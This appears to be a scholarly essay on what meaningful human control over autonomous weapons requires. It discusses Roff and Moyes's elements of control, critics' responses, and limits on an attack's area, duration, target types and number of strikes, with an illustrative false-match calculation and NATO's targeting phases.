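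It also did not define "operator". In a follow-up post, *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015), Roff pointed out that the word could cover the airman who pushes the button, the commander who gives the order, and even the programmer who chose the software's training data. If the programmer's choice of data counts as selection by a human, hardly any weapon is autonomous. Roff called the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons one without a difference.

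So she turned the question about autonomy into one about control, and asked at which decision people exercise it. That decision might be the choice of the convoy, the choice of the square on the map that the convoy occupies, or the choice of which ship to attack when the weapon arrives, which no person makes. She said she could not fully answer this question.

The answer seems to depend on what is in the convoy and why the commander is attacking it. If it consists of four similar warships and the commander wants to weaken the enemy's fleet, it hardly matters which one the missile hits, and the person who chose the convoy made the important decision. But if a hospital ship is sailing with them, the choice of ship on arrival determines whether the missile hits a lawful target. If the commander wants to stop a landing and only one ship carries troops, that choice determines whether the attack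 achieves its purpose.

### A ladder of decisions

Roff's first proposal was to trace decisions from the commander down to the targeteer or weaponeer, the specialists who work out what to strike and with which weapon. At each level, one asks who decides, on what basis, and from what information, some of which may come from machines. She suggested this instead of treating control as a question of whether a human deliberates at every step and pulls the trigger.

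In a hypothetical attack with LRASM, an anti-ship missile, a commander decides to stop an enemy landing on an island. Her staff conclude that sinking the troop transports would stop it. Analysts work out which convoy the transports are in and where it will be by evening. A weaponeer chooses the missile, sets the area it may search and loads a description of a transport. An aircrew launches it. These decisions narrow down what the missile can hit before it picks a ship, and an inspector can examine each one. If the staff had named only "enemy shipping", nobody would have decided which kind of ship to attack, and the missile's sorting on arrival would replace that decision.

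Roff hoped that this exercise would show which weapons are appropriate for which decisions, and perhaps that some weapons are never acceptable. The exercise describes military practice better than a single yes or no. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the example of a squad that enters a building to kill enemy fighters. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to judge whether the person in the room is a combatant. Horowitz and Scharre consider all these decisions significant and do not single one out as the point of control.

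However, the ladder doesn't show where control ends. A commenter on Roff's post, who liked the ladder best, argued that LRASM differs only in degree from older homing missiles. If it reliably hits a particular kind of ship, the commenter wrote, humans are still doing the targeting, "just at a greater degree of abstraction". That is fair, but small increases in abstraction can add up until a person has selected almost nothing. A person can select this ship, the ships in this convoy, any destroyer in this strait, or any enemy warship anywhere. The Geneva chair's 2026 distinction between a specific group and a class of targets falls between the second and third of these.

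States could agree on a line and forbid any automation beyond it, but Roff worried that this would create a perverse incentive to build weapons right up to the line. Gubrud's account of the Pentagon directive gives her some support. The directive exempted semi-autonomous weapons from two rounds of certification, even though they could seek, identify and prioritise targets as long as a human had "selected" them. Gubrud judged in 2015 that the frontier of the robot arms race lay almost entirely among weapons that could pass as semi-autonomous. He does not show that the exemption caused this, and homing weapons are much older than the directive, but the exemption gave developers an obvious reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label.

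### Control defined by its absence

Her second proposal was to define meaningful control by what it is not. She took the model from American law on covert action. The Intelligence Authorization Act of 1991 defines covert action very vaguely and then lists, in more concrete terms, things that do not count, such as intelligence gathering and routine diplomatic operations. Roff gave two clear cases of control that is meaningless:

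- Someone launches a weapon without any consideration of the targets, the likely consequences, and the presence of civilians or civilian objects.
- Someone launches a weapon that patrols perpetually.

Roff did not argue for these cases at length. In the first, the commander is at fault, since a more careful one could launch the same weapon at the same place and have meaningful control. In the second, care at launch does not help. However well the commander has studied the area, her knowledge will go out of date if the weapon patrols forever, and it may still be striking targets after the war has ended. Roff does not discuss whether a supervisor could make control meaningful in the second case. A crew that watched in shifts and could call the weapon off would presumably make some difference, though Hawley's evidence about long, uneventful watches suggests the difference might not be large.

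The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) would reject the first case. He imagines firing a gun blindly into the air. He accepts that he would not have meaningful control over where each bullet lands, but he thinks he would clearly have meaningful control over the gun, and would be using it in a grossly negligent and criminal way. He argues that if uncertainty about where the bullets land were enough to destroy control, a gust of wind would destroy it too.

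The argument about wind works against anyone who equates control with certainty about the result, but Roff does not equate them. Her test separates a marksman who allows for the wind from the man firing into the air, because only the marksman has considered where the bullet may go. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what is being controlled. Wood means control over the weapon, whereas Roff's case fits better with control over the attack. A commander who gave no thought to civilians should not be able to plead that he was not in control, and Wood's wording has the advantage that nobody could mistake it for such an excuse.

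Roff then wrote that states would have to settle whether a weapon may strike any target it finds in a given area or only targets that someone identified beforehand. They might also have to reveal how they confirm targets and how large an area they allow. If the search area ends up looking like the entire Pacific Ocean, she wrote, the question of what is "meaningful" comes up again. She gave no maximum size and did not go so far as to say that control over such a search would be meaningless. Still, the example shows how preselection can become a formality when someone has chosen a type of ship and drawn a boundary on a chart that leaves out very little.

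A rough calculation shows how fast a search area can grow. Suppose an aircraft spots an enemy destroyer and then loses it, and the destroyer can sail at 30 knots in any direction. After an hour, it is somewhere in a circle of about 2,800 square nautical miles. After ten hours, the circle is a hundred times as large. If there is one civilian ship for every 1,000 square nautical miles, a missile that searches the whole circle has to tell the destroyer from about three other ships after one hour and about 280 after ten. The missile and its operator are the same in both cases, but the people who set the search area know less about what is in it after ten hours.

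Longer-ranged missiles make such searches easier, because a missile with twice the range can reach four times the area. Keller, in *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range*, reports that a new version of LRASM is expected to use AI to help identify targets. Newdick (2026), in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles*, reports that once the B-52 carries LRASM, all three of the US Air Force's bomber types will have it. Commanders can still set a small search area.

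Roff admitted that her negative definition would be "cold comfort" to people who want to ban autonomous weapons outright. She wrote that a ban requires a positive definition. We can know that a perpetual patrol is unacceptable without knowing whether a six-hour patrol is. She seems right about a ban on autonomous weapons as a class, but states could still prohibit clear cases one at a time, such as weapons with no time limit. That rule could be abused in the same way as a line on the ladder, because a developer could comply by building a weapon that patrols for a year.

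### Crootof on a phrase without agreed content

Roff claims that a person's control over a weapon can be meaningless, not that the phrase "meaningful human control" is worthless. Her two proposals were attempts to make the phrase usable.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, found that the phrase had broad support but no agreed content. One state might take it to require that an informed person approve each action of a weapon. Another might require only that a person can veto those actions, and a third might think that the original programming supplies enough human control. All three could endorse the phrase, which may help explain the rapid growth in support across the spectrum of opinion that Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Filling the Empty Box*.

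Crootof does not dismiss the phrase "meaningful human control", because the extremes are clear. A well-trained and informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is in control, while a poorly trained person who just presses a button is a rubber stamp and likely a scapegoat. Many cases in between are unclear, including cyber defences that have to react faster than anyone could approve. Crootof thinks sharper definitions help but also shift the argument to new words. Horowitz and Scharre, for example, want operators to make informed and conscious decisions, to have sufficient information to ensure that what they do is lawful, and to have proper training on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. Crootof expects states to argue next about what "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" mean.

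She thinks vagueness can even be useful. States often find it easier to agree on a principle first and work out its meaning later. The law of war already prohibits weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", which settles the extreme cases but leaves others open to disagreement. When campaigners argued that this rule already outlawed anti-personnel mines, the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such.

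Her comparison also bears on Roff's remark that a ban needs a positive definition. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can use it in a way that distinguishes lawful from unlawful targets. This definition is negative, and it still supports a prohibition. But it did not settle the dispute over mines, so it would also give little reassurance to campaigners who want certainty.

Crootof insists that no interpretation of meaningful human control may weaken the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. She argues that a precision-guided munition is often safer for soldiers and civilians than a bomber with a pilot, and that a rule favouring the pilot for the sake of human control would get people killed. She also denies that control guarantees accountability. If an informed operator launched a well-tested autonomous weapon that behaved unexpectedly and hit civilians, nobody would be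 liable under her reading of international criminal law unless someone had acted wilfully.

### Between a ban and an empty phrase

The lack of agreement on what meaningful human control requires creates a dilemma, because a strong standard amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons and a weak one excludes very little.

In 2014, ICRAC proposed a strong version whose minimum requirement was close to Sharkey's ideal level of control, including full awareness of the target area and the ability to abort. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They argue that a standard that would outlaw the sling fails to capture what is new about autonomy. Wood calls some strong readings "bans in disguise". Requiring people to directly control every individual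 attack would prohibit any weapon from operating without a human in or on the loop, including some anti-missile defences that he considers unobjectionable.

Wood's charge need not embarrass campaigners for a ban. Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee meaningful human control, and Wood acknowledges that such groups do not hide their aim. His charge is more damaging to someone who presents the standard as a test that an autonomous weapon might pass and then sets terms that none could meet. The charge also depends on treating each strike as a separate attack, which Wood notes the law does not do. People could control an attack while the weapon picks individual targets within it.

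Meaningful human control can easily be defined too weakly. The certification article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* observes that it could mean merely that a human has to initiate the launch. That would allow a weapon that patrols forever, since somebody launched it. Counting the original programming as control excludes no more, because people program every computer-guided weapon. Gubrud remarks that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre shared some of this worry, although Scharre had been a principal author of the Pentagon directive that Gubrud was attacking. They warned that without a clear definition, the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to resolve the problem.

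Horowitz and Scharre use much the same method as Roff to find a standard between the two extremes, so the dilemma is not decisive. In their version of the button-presser example, a person fires a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as being in control because the pilot uses that information to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. Their standard excludes the button-presser and allows the pilot, so it is neither a ban nor empty, though people will dispute many of the cases in between.

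It is less clear how much Roff's own cases exclude. The law of war already forbids attacking without any thought for civilians, whatever the weapon, so her first case adds little. In a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, she doubted that any military would launch a lot of weapons without knowing where they would land. The perpetual patrol and the ocean-sized search area are more useful examples, because a conscientious staff could plan either one after considering everything it knew.

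### Roff's essay of 2024

Ten years after her post, Roff wrote in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that the debate had misunderstood the concept. She was responding to a conference in Vienna that had just brought together people from more than 140 countries, with human control as its main theme. Writing as one of the concept's originators, she insisted that the relevant control is a set of processes and rules that people create and govern, and that it has never meant physical control over a weapon.

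Roff mainly argues that absolute physical control has never existed in war. Once someone releases an arrow or a nuclear weapon, they can no longer physically control it. People control force by other means, including tests, doctrine, and rules about who may authorise an attack. A commander who has authority to use force can delegate parts of the task, and Roff thinks the real difficulty with autonomous weapons is how much the commander may delegate. Using a weapon that does not comply with the rules is impermissible.

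Roff thinks talk of "the loop" misleads because it draws attention to whether a human pulls a trigger or oversees the machine, and treats that person's presence as control. She told the Carnegie Council that she hates the phrase "human in the loop" and never made it a requirement. She would rather ask what the system does, where the human fits in, and how much attention the human needs to do the job properly. Answering those questions means examining the design of alerts and displays, which the Defense Science Board had identified as a weakness in Patriot. She also thinks an obsession with the trigger can lead to more deaths. Someone who prefers an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon, only because a human fires the mortar, may cause more harm.

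Roff's history is slightly oversimplified. Article 36 asked from the start for a positive action by an operator, and by 2016, as Crootof reports, its list of requirements included "a potential for timely intervention". A person who can stop a weapon in flight has a good deal of what most people would call physical control. The example of the arrow, which nobody could recall, also doesn't settle what to require today, because commanders can abort some modern missiles and so can fulfil the legal duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful. Roff recognised part of this problem in the interview when she asked what limits on distance and time are appropriate if the situation may change and nobody can recall the weapon.

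### When people follow the rules without thinking

Roff's cases from 2014 are a good test of the definition from 2024, because an organisation can follow a process without anyone in it thinking. A headquarters could have an exemplary procedure for autonomous weapons, with a form that has boxes for the target, the expected effects and the risk to civilians. An officer could tick each box, a lawyer could sign, and a commander could approve the fortieth form of the day. They would all have followed the procedure without considering the targets, the consequences or the civilians, which was Roff's first example of meaningless control.

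A state could also write a rule that permits a perpetual patrol, hold all the proper reviews and launch the weapon on a valid order. It could authorise a search of the whole Pacific in the same way. If control is just a set of processes and rules, people have control in each of these cases. Patriot is a real example of this danger, because the mere presence of a person at the console was enough to satisfy the rule on "positive human control".

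Roff could answer that she never said any rules would do. In the essay she expects the rules to uphold the law of war, and her cases from 2014 could serve as limits on what they may permit. The two texts then fit together fairly well, since the ladder and the essay both place much of the control in decisions that commanders and their staff make before launch. But an inspector can learn only where to look from "processes and rules", and must still find out whether the people on each rung considered what they were approving. Records would help. If a headquarters has never rejected or changed a proposed attack, it may be approving them without scrutiny, although it may also have received unusually good proposals.

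Control over purpose and scope can become as meaningless as supervision. The woman at the console rubber-stamped the strikes. Her superiors did the same when they accepted the software's list unchanged, so they had no more real control over the purpose of the attacks than she had over each strike.

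## What would control over the purpose and scope of an attack consist of?

To control the purpose and scope of an attack, a commander would need to know what it should achieve and set limits tight enough that they can foresee what the weapon might do. A commander who signs forty approval forms in a day has authority over the attacks but may know almost nothing about them. Article 36 and Roff worked out much of what control involves, starting with how much fighting a single decision may cover.

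### The individual attack as the unit of control

Article 36 concludes that people must make new legal judgements for each attack, because the law of war's duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution call for judgements about a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. On this view, a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next until a person has made a new legal judgement and has some means of acting on it. The weapon also may not set its own military objective. Article 36 argues that a state that programmed these judgements into a weapon beforehand would abandon the case-by-case assessment on which the rules depend.

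One attack may include several strikes, so how strict this requirement is depends on how broadly "attack" is defined. Military planners distinguish the tactical level, where units fight locally, from the operational level of a campaign and the strategic level of a whole war. Roff and Moyes place attacks at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law calls for human judgement. In their account, approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it.

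Suppose an army treated a month of strikes on enemy supply trucks across a province as one attack. The commander decides once that cutting the enemy's supplies justifies the civilian harm she expects, and releases a hundred weapons. In the third week, one of them destroys a half-empty truck beside a crowded clinic. Taken alone, that strike does far more civilian harm than destroying the truck could justify, but it barely changes the total for the month. Article 36 warns that armed forces could approve a large operation on its broad expected outcome even though it includes actions that would be violations in themselves. The commander also could not have known at the start of the month that a truck would park by the clinic. A commander who assesses a smaller area over a shorter time can take account of particular risks to civilians.

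Article 36 expects the meaning of "attack" to stretch gradually. As weapons search wider areas for longer, armed forces may come to call everything a weapon does after launch a single attack. States are supposed to review new weapons for compliance with the law, but a weapon will pass more easily if it has led to a broader meaning of "attack", so Article 36 doubts that national reviews alone are enough.

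Article 36 admits that the law does not specify how large an attack may be. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, a law article, finds that the law requires a reasonable human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but treats where as an open question. Horowitz and Scharre ask why people should control individual attacks in particular, when they could also exercise control through the rules of engagement or the weapon's design. Roff herself wrote in 2024 that the concept of an individual attack makes sense but is less useful in reviewing a weapon, because a reviewer asks only whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully.

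Her point seems right about reviews, but a commander has to decide whether to use the weapon at a particular time and place, and a favourable review does not settle that. The individual attack is a good unit for that decision, but choosing it does not determine how many kilometres or hours are too many.

### Roff and Moyes's four elements

In their 2016 briefing, Roff and Moyes first asked what helps people control any technology, and then applied the answer to weapons. They proposed four elements:

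1. *Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.* The weapon behaves as its users expect and seldom fails. When it does fail, it does so without catastrophe. Users can find out what goals and constraints it is working under, through displays that suit real operators and not just "an ideal user in a lab".
2. *Accurate information.* Users understand the outcome they are seeking, the technology, and the context in which it will operate.
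3. *Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention.* A person starts the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and something can intervene afterwards.
4. *Accountability to a certain standard.* Identifiable people answer for what they start, and they know beforehand that they will face consequences. The organisations that produce the weapon and the information are accountable too.

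The requirement for information about the outcome means that a person must also know the purpose of the attack, because someone who does not know the commander's intent cannot tell whether the weapon is achieving it. Moyes describes control over a weapon as a means of achieving that intent, which includes the consequences the commander wants to avoid.

Information about context matters because a weapon's predictability depends on its surroundings as well as its design. A sensor that reliably picks out tanks in an empty desert may perform badly among combine harvesters. Laboratory tests therefore cannot establish that a weapon is predictable everywhere, and Roff and Moyes want the technology to come with guidance on where it may be used.

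The potential for intervention keeps some supervision in the scheme, though less than operator supervision requires. Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, so an automatic cut-off might qualify. Moyes also links the need for intervention to how long the weapon operates. In his Geneva background paper, he says that a weapon operating for longer "may" need some capacity for it. In his chapter of *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the ICRC's record of an expert meeting, he says more firmly that a clear capacity "will be necessary". On either wording, a weapon that searches a surveyed hillside for twenty minutes has less need for this capacity than one that patrols all day.

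Roff and Moyes set no minimum for any element, because they think choosing a threshold is political. Moyes says that the elements add up to an overall extent of control, which suggests that more of one could make up for less of another. But he also says that each has a test of sufficiency, so such trade-offs must have limits. For example, a very accurate weapon would not make up for a user who did not know why the target mattered.

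### Before, during and after a war

Roff and Moyes spread these elements over three layers, which they call *ante bellum*, *in bello* and *post bellum*: before, during and after conflict.

Before a war, people design, develop, buy and train with weapons. Roff and Moyes think ethical limits can influence this work, and cite the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared the results. But Roff and Moyes acknowledge that designers have no agreed form of human control to build in.

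During a war, a commander considers a weapon and the guidance that comes with it, and decides whether to use the weapon in a particular place. She weighs what she expects it to achieve against the risk of unwanted outcomes. Roff and Moyes treat control over these attacks as the central concern and the reason for embedding control in the other two layers.

Accountability applies after something has gone wrong. Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are answerable for crimes by subordinates over whom they had "effective control". Roff and Moyes want the law to treat an autonomous weapon as a tool, so that responsibility stays with people. Roff also compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly can be guilty of dereliction of duty, and so could a commander who neglected a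 weapon.

The Patriot software's criteria and the crews' training belong to the first layer, so a rule about how a crew acted on the night would not have covered them.

### Commanders' judgement and weapons that learn

In December 2016, Roff presented another paper to the Geneva delegates, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?* According to the summary in Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), she argued that if the law requires human beings to make the decisions that uphold distinction, proportionality and precaution, then states must seriously limit how they deploy autonomous weapons so that commanders can still make those decisions. The argument does not depend on machines being bad at recognising targets. Better recognition would make a weapon more predictable and might let a commander responsibly approve a larger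 attack, but the commander would still have to make the judgement.

Roff concluded that weapons capable of learning are unacceptable, because commanders would have serious difficulty knowing their likely effects. This objection is strongest against a weapon that keeps learning in use. Engineers can train a recognition program on many images, freeze it, and test the frozen version, so the commander launches the program they tested. If the program keeps adjusting itself in the field, the test results describe an earlier version. It might attack only one model of rocket launcher at first and, after a few apparent successes, begin attacking any long vehicle with a raised frame. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) identifies a related problem for legal reviews. Software changes can alter how people exercise control and so call for a new review, which is hard to arrange for a weapon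 that changes by itself.

A frozen program can still respond to an irrelevant feature, such as the snow behind the wolves in Schwarz's example. Some limits could also hold in a weapon that keeps learning. If engineers keep the geographic boundary, the time limit and the number of warheads outside the part of the software that learns, the weapon may change what it recognises but not where, when or how often it strikes. That weakens the case for prohibiting every learning weapon in every setting, but it does not meet Roff's requirement, because the commander still could not say what the weapon would take for a target.

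### Control and judgement

The title of Roff's December paper refers to a dispute over wording. Instead of "meaningful human control", United States policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Matthew Miller, *Command Responsibility*, 2021). American diplomats said in Geneva in April 2016 that they preferred this wording, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016).

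Roff argued that the two phrases mean essentially the same thing. In her later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she explained that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons, which is also the starting point for meaningful human control. She then matched the duties of commanders to two terms in American doctrine. Positive control ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, and negative control prevents unauthorised use. For the munition over the hillside, positive control would mean that it attacks the radar as ordered, while negative control would mean that it attacks nothing else and makes no attack after twenty minutes. Limits on scope mainly provide negative control.

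*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a case study of American rules, quotes the argument that an operator could have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgement, by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends. If that is possible, control and judgement are different things.

But Roff and Moyes would not call this operator's control meaningful, since their second premise excludes someone who merely presses a button. The counterexample works only if "control" means power over the machine, whereas Roff's fuller meaning already includes judgement. Article 36 explained the relation most clearly in 2017, when it described control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the working of a technology. A commander who judges wisely but launches a weapon that ignores the boundary she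 set has judgement without control. The two phrases can therefore support the same policy, as Roff says, but only if each side reads its own phrase generously. The Geneva drafts now use both "judgement" and "control", though Reaching Critical Will reports that Austria and Belgium would have preferred to include "meaningful" as well.

### Horowitz and Scharre's components

Horowitz and Scharre based their 2015 standard on how people already use weapons in ground, air and naval combat, and in the automatic defences that at least 30 countries possess. They found three components common to these uses: informed and conscious decisions, sufficient information to ensure that an action is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. These are the components whose wording Crootof questioned.

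This overlaps a good deal with Roff and Moyes's list, but Horowitz and Scharre do not require anyone to be able to intervene after launch. They consider a "fire and forget" missile under control if trained operators understand how it will behave in a given environment and what its limits are. The hillside commander could meet their standard more easily than Roff and Moyes's.

Horowitz and Scharre also allow one person to choose the target and another to release the weapon, each answering for their own part, so no operator needs to know everything about the attack. Moyes accepts that the information comes from many people and machines, but insists that an understanding of the outcome, the technology and the context must come together at some point. His condition is safer because, without it, the operator could say that her superiors had chosen the targets, while they could say that the software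 had. Horowitz and Scharre warn that relying on others "does not mean blind trust", but a rule that somebody must understand the whole attack is easier to check.

Another difference concerns purpose. Horowitz and Scharre ask for enough information to judge whether an action is lawful, while Roff and Moyes ask users to understand the outcome. These requirements overlap, because weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires some idea of what the attack would gain. They still differ, because a lawful attack may achieve nothing useful.

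Horowitz and Scharre think a definition of meaningful human control is impractical if it rules out weapons that armed forces now use without controversy. Basing the standard on present practice keeps it realistic, but also makes it hard to use the standard to show that present practice is wrong. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should shape expectations for the future.

### What each limit lets a commander foresee

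Both standards require people to have enough information, which is difficult when the weapon picks its own target. Limits on scope reduce how much people need to know, and armed forces already use them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes anti-radar weapons, anti-tank weapons and long-range anti-ship missiles that make the final target selection within parameters people set in advance. It adds that people can decide beforehand what a weapon may do if it loses contact with its operator. Four limits matter most, and the Geneva drafts contain similar ones.

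If a weapon is limited to certain types of target, the commander needs to know both what those types are and what else its sensors cannot distinguish from them. Article 36's 2017 paper proposes that reviewers ask which military objects fall within a target profile, which other objects or people might, and what conditions make the matching less reliable. Engineers can quantify some of this. Jacques (2002), who modelled munitions that search a wide area for targets, used a "confusion matrix", a table of how often the recognition software reports each kind of object correctly or mistakes it for another. From such a table, a commander could learn that her weapon mistakes one fuel lorry in twenty for a missile launcher, but she would still need to know whether there were any fuel lorries in the area.

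Limiting the area of an attack lets a commander find out what is there. Her staff can photograph ten square kilometres, mark any clinics and schools, and ask who uses the roads, but they cannot do this for a whole province. Moyes points out that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a small one on land, so no single size limit would suit every environment. In equally complex surroundings, though, a larger area means less predictability and less control.

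Control over the scope of an attack includes limiting its duration, because a survey of the area goes out of date as people and vehicles come and go. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares this to archery. An expert archer senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, and the arrow's flight is short enough that the lull probably lasts. Control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between the decision and its consequences, and on what could change in between. With a time limit, the commander needs to foresee only the next half-hour or few hours. It also limits how far her own plans can change while the weapon is still following the old ones. The time limit should be counted from when her staff collected the information, since even a half-hour search may rely on week-old photographs.

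**Number of engagements.** With a cap on engagements, the commander knows the maximum number of strikes an attack can involve, while the other three limits help her estimate what will probably happen. A munition that dives into its target can attack only once, which Jacques treats as the distinctive feature of these weapons. But an army that launches fifty of them can make fifty strikes, so the cap has to apply to the attack as a whole.

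These limits depend on one another. Article 36 suggests that a weapon with broad target profiles might need to be confined to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with narrow profiles. A weapon that attacks anything hot and metallic might be acceptable for ten minutes over a minefield that nobody enters.

### An invented example of false matches

Suppose a weapon is looking for missile launchers in a district where some civilian vehicles resemble them. The number of times it can be expected to mistake a civilian vehicle for a launcher is:

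expected false matches = (d + rT) × A × p

Here *d* is the number of lookalikes per square kilometre at the start, *r* is the number that arrive per square kilometre each hour, *T* is the duration in hours, *A* is the area in square kilometres, and *p* is the chance that the weapon mistakes a given lookalike for a launcher. The bracket is the number of lookalikes the weapon meets in each square kilometre, including those that arrive during the search.

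Suppose there is one lookalike for every 50 square kilometres (d = 0.02), one more arrives each hour for every 100 square kilometres (r = 0.01), and the weapon mistakes one lookalike in 20 for a target (p = 0.05). In a half-hour search of 10 square kilometres, the weapon encounters an average of 0.25 lookalikes and makes 0.0125 false matches, or one in every 80 searches. In a ten-hour search of 1,000 square kilometres, it encounters an average of 120 lookalikes and makes six false matches.

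| Area | Duration | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | half an hour | 0.0125 | 1.2% |
| 10 km² | 10 hours | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 km² | half an hour | 1.25 | 71% |
| 1,000 km² | 10 hours | 6 | 99.8% |

The weapon is equally good at recognising launchers in all four searches. Making the area 100 times larger produces 100 times as many false matches, but making the search 20 times longer produces only 4.8 times as many, because most of the lookalikes in the short search were already there when it began. Duration would matter more on a busy road, where *r* is higher. To make the largest search as safe as the smallest by improving recognition alone, engineers would have to cut the error rate from one in 20 to one in 9,600.

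The calculation assumes that the average density, the arrival rate and the error rate are the same throughout the area and the period. It also assumes that the weapon examines every lookalike exactly once and keeps searching until time runs out, and that the enemy does not try to fool it. The last column also assumes that lookalikes turn up independently of one another, following a Poisson distribution. Jacques distributed false targets over the search area this way, as did Rosario (2007) in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a US Air Force thesis that took their density from battlefield intelligence.

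Real vehicles bunch together in car parks and convoys, and intelligence can be wrong. If the staff missed nine-tenths of the lookalikes present at the start, so that *d* is really 0.2, the small search makes about 0.1 false matches and the large one 15. The small search is then about eight times as dangerous as the staff believed, but it will still probably harm nobody by mistake. Tight limits give some protection against both bad estimates and bad recognition.

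Each false match leads to a wrong strike if nothing stops the weapon. A cap of one engagement limits wrong strikes to one, however mistaken the estimates are. That is a valuable guarantee, but the one permitted strike may still be wrong. Suppose there is one real launcher in the area, the weapon always recognises it, and the weapon is equally likely to encounter it at any point among the false matches. In the small search, the single strike hits the launcher more than 99 per cent of the time. In the large search, it hits the launcher only about one time in six. The cap prevents five of the six expected errors in the large search, but the weapon is still more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a launcher. A cap on strikes also does not limit deaths, because one of those vehicles might be a bus carrying many people.

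### Scope without purpose, and purpose without scope

Suppose an officer authorises a weapon to destroy one bridge, with one strike, between two and three in the morning, when nobody crosses it. She can foresee almost everything the weapon will do. But she chose the bridge because it was on a list, and nobody has asked whether her own army will need it the next day. The limits keep the damage small, but they are not a reason to destroy the bridge. She also cannot judge whether even a small risk to a night watchman is excessive, because she does not know what the strike would gain.

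A commander needs a purpose to set sensible limits on an attack. The commander on the hillside allowed twenty minutes because that was how long the rescue helicopter needed to get past the radar. Without the helicopter, he would have had no reason to choose twenty minutes over two hours, and might have allowed as long as the fuel lasted.

An order can also fail in the opposite way, by having a clear purpose but hardly any limits. Suppose an admiral orders a group of autonomous weapons to keep a strait open for supply ships until the war ends. He knows exactly what he wants and can justify it, but he cannot say when the weapons will attack, how many targets they will attack, or whether those targets will be patrol boats, coastal radars or a fishing boat with an unusual aerial. He has approved a whole campaign rather than a single attack. The Future of Life Institute, which funded Roff's work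 with Moyes, suggests in an article on her research that such orders may become more common, because developers want newer systems to handle more tasks and vaguer ones.

The reason for an attack can also disappear after launch while the weapon is still within its limits. If the helicopter turns back in the fifth minute, the commander no longer has a reason to attack the radar, but the munition will still attack it. The time limit reduces this risk by leaving the munition only fifteen more minutes in which to attack.

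## Who decides the purpose of an attack?

On the hillside, one commander chose the purpose of the attack, set its limits and gave the order. In a large air campaign, many people share these decisions, and the pilot who releases the bomb may have had no part in choosing the target. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof traced who makes each decision. She spoke with more than fifty practitioners, including commanders, intelligence officers and legal advisers, and took part in targeting courses and war games.

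### The six phases of targeting

NATO's doctrine divides targeting into six phases. Before the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a representative, has to decide that the alliance will intervene. The council sets the political aims, any restrictions, and broad sets of permitted targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Governments therefore begin to select targets before the military process formally starts.

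Suppose, for illustration, that the alliance is defending a member state against an armoured invasion.

1. *Objectives.* The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns the council's aims into military tasks together with the commanders of the air, land, sea and special forces. They work from the council's guidance and the mandate for the operation. Here they decide to halt the tanks by cutting off their fuel.
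2. *Target development.* Intelligence staff study the enemy's fuel system and propose a pumping station. Other staff check the intelligence, the law and the fit with the commander's objective. The commander then hears from a board of advisers and national representatives, and approves, rejects or suspends the target.
3. *Capabilities analysis.* Specialists recommend a weapon, or a non-lethal method, that would put the station out of action. They also estimate the civilian harm.
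4. *Decision and assignment.* The joint force commander gives final approval to the list of targets and the means of attacking them, and assigns the pumping station to the air forces along with any restrictions.
5. *Planning and execution.* Air planners go through similar steps in finer detail, and a crew carries out the attack.
6. *Assessment.* Analysts judge whether the bombs hit the station, whether the attack was lawful and whether the tanks are running short of fuel. Commanders use the results to adjust their objectives.

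The phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one.

The decision to cut off the tanks' fuel sets the purpose of bombing the pumping station, and target development connects that purpose to a particular building. Analysts study how the whole fuel system works, because a target may matter mainly for what depends on it. This can take months. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where hitting the wrong point could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins a plant that the attacker may later have to pay for.

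Staff then vet the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the building has the function they think it has. They validate it by asking whether the attack would be lawful and serve the commander's objective, and what would happen if they left the target alone. Ekelhof heard one estimate at the Pentagon that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

The purpose can still be lost as orders pass down the chain of command. The council's guidance is often vague, and US Air Force doctrine warns that people absorbed in daily operations can slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

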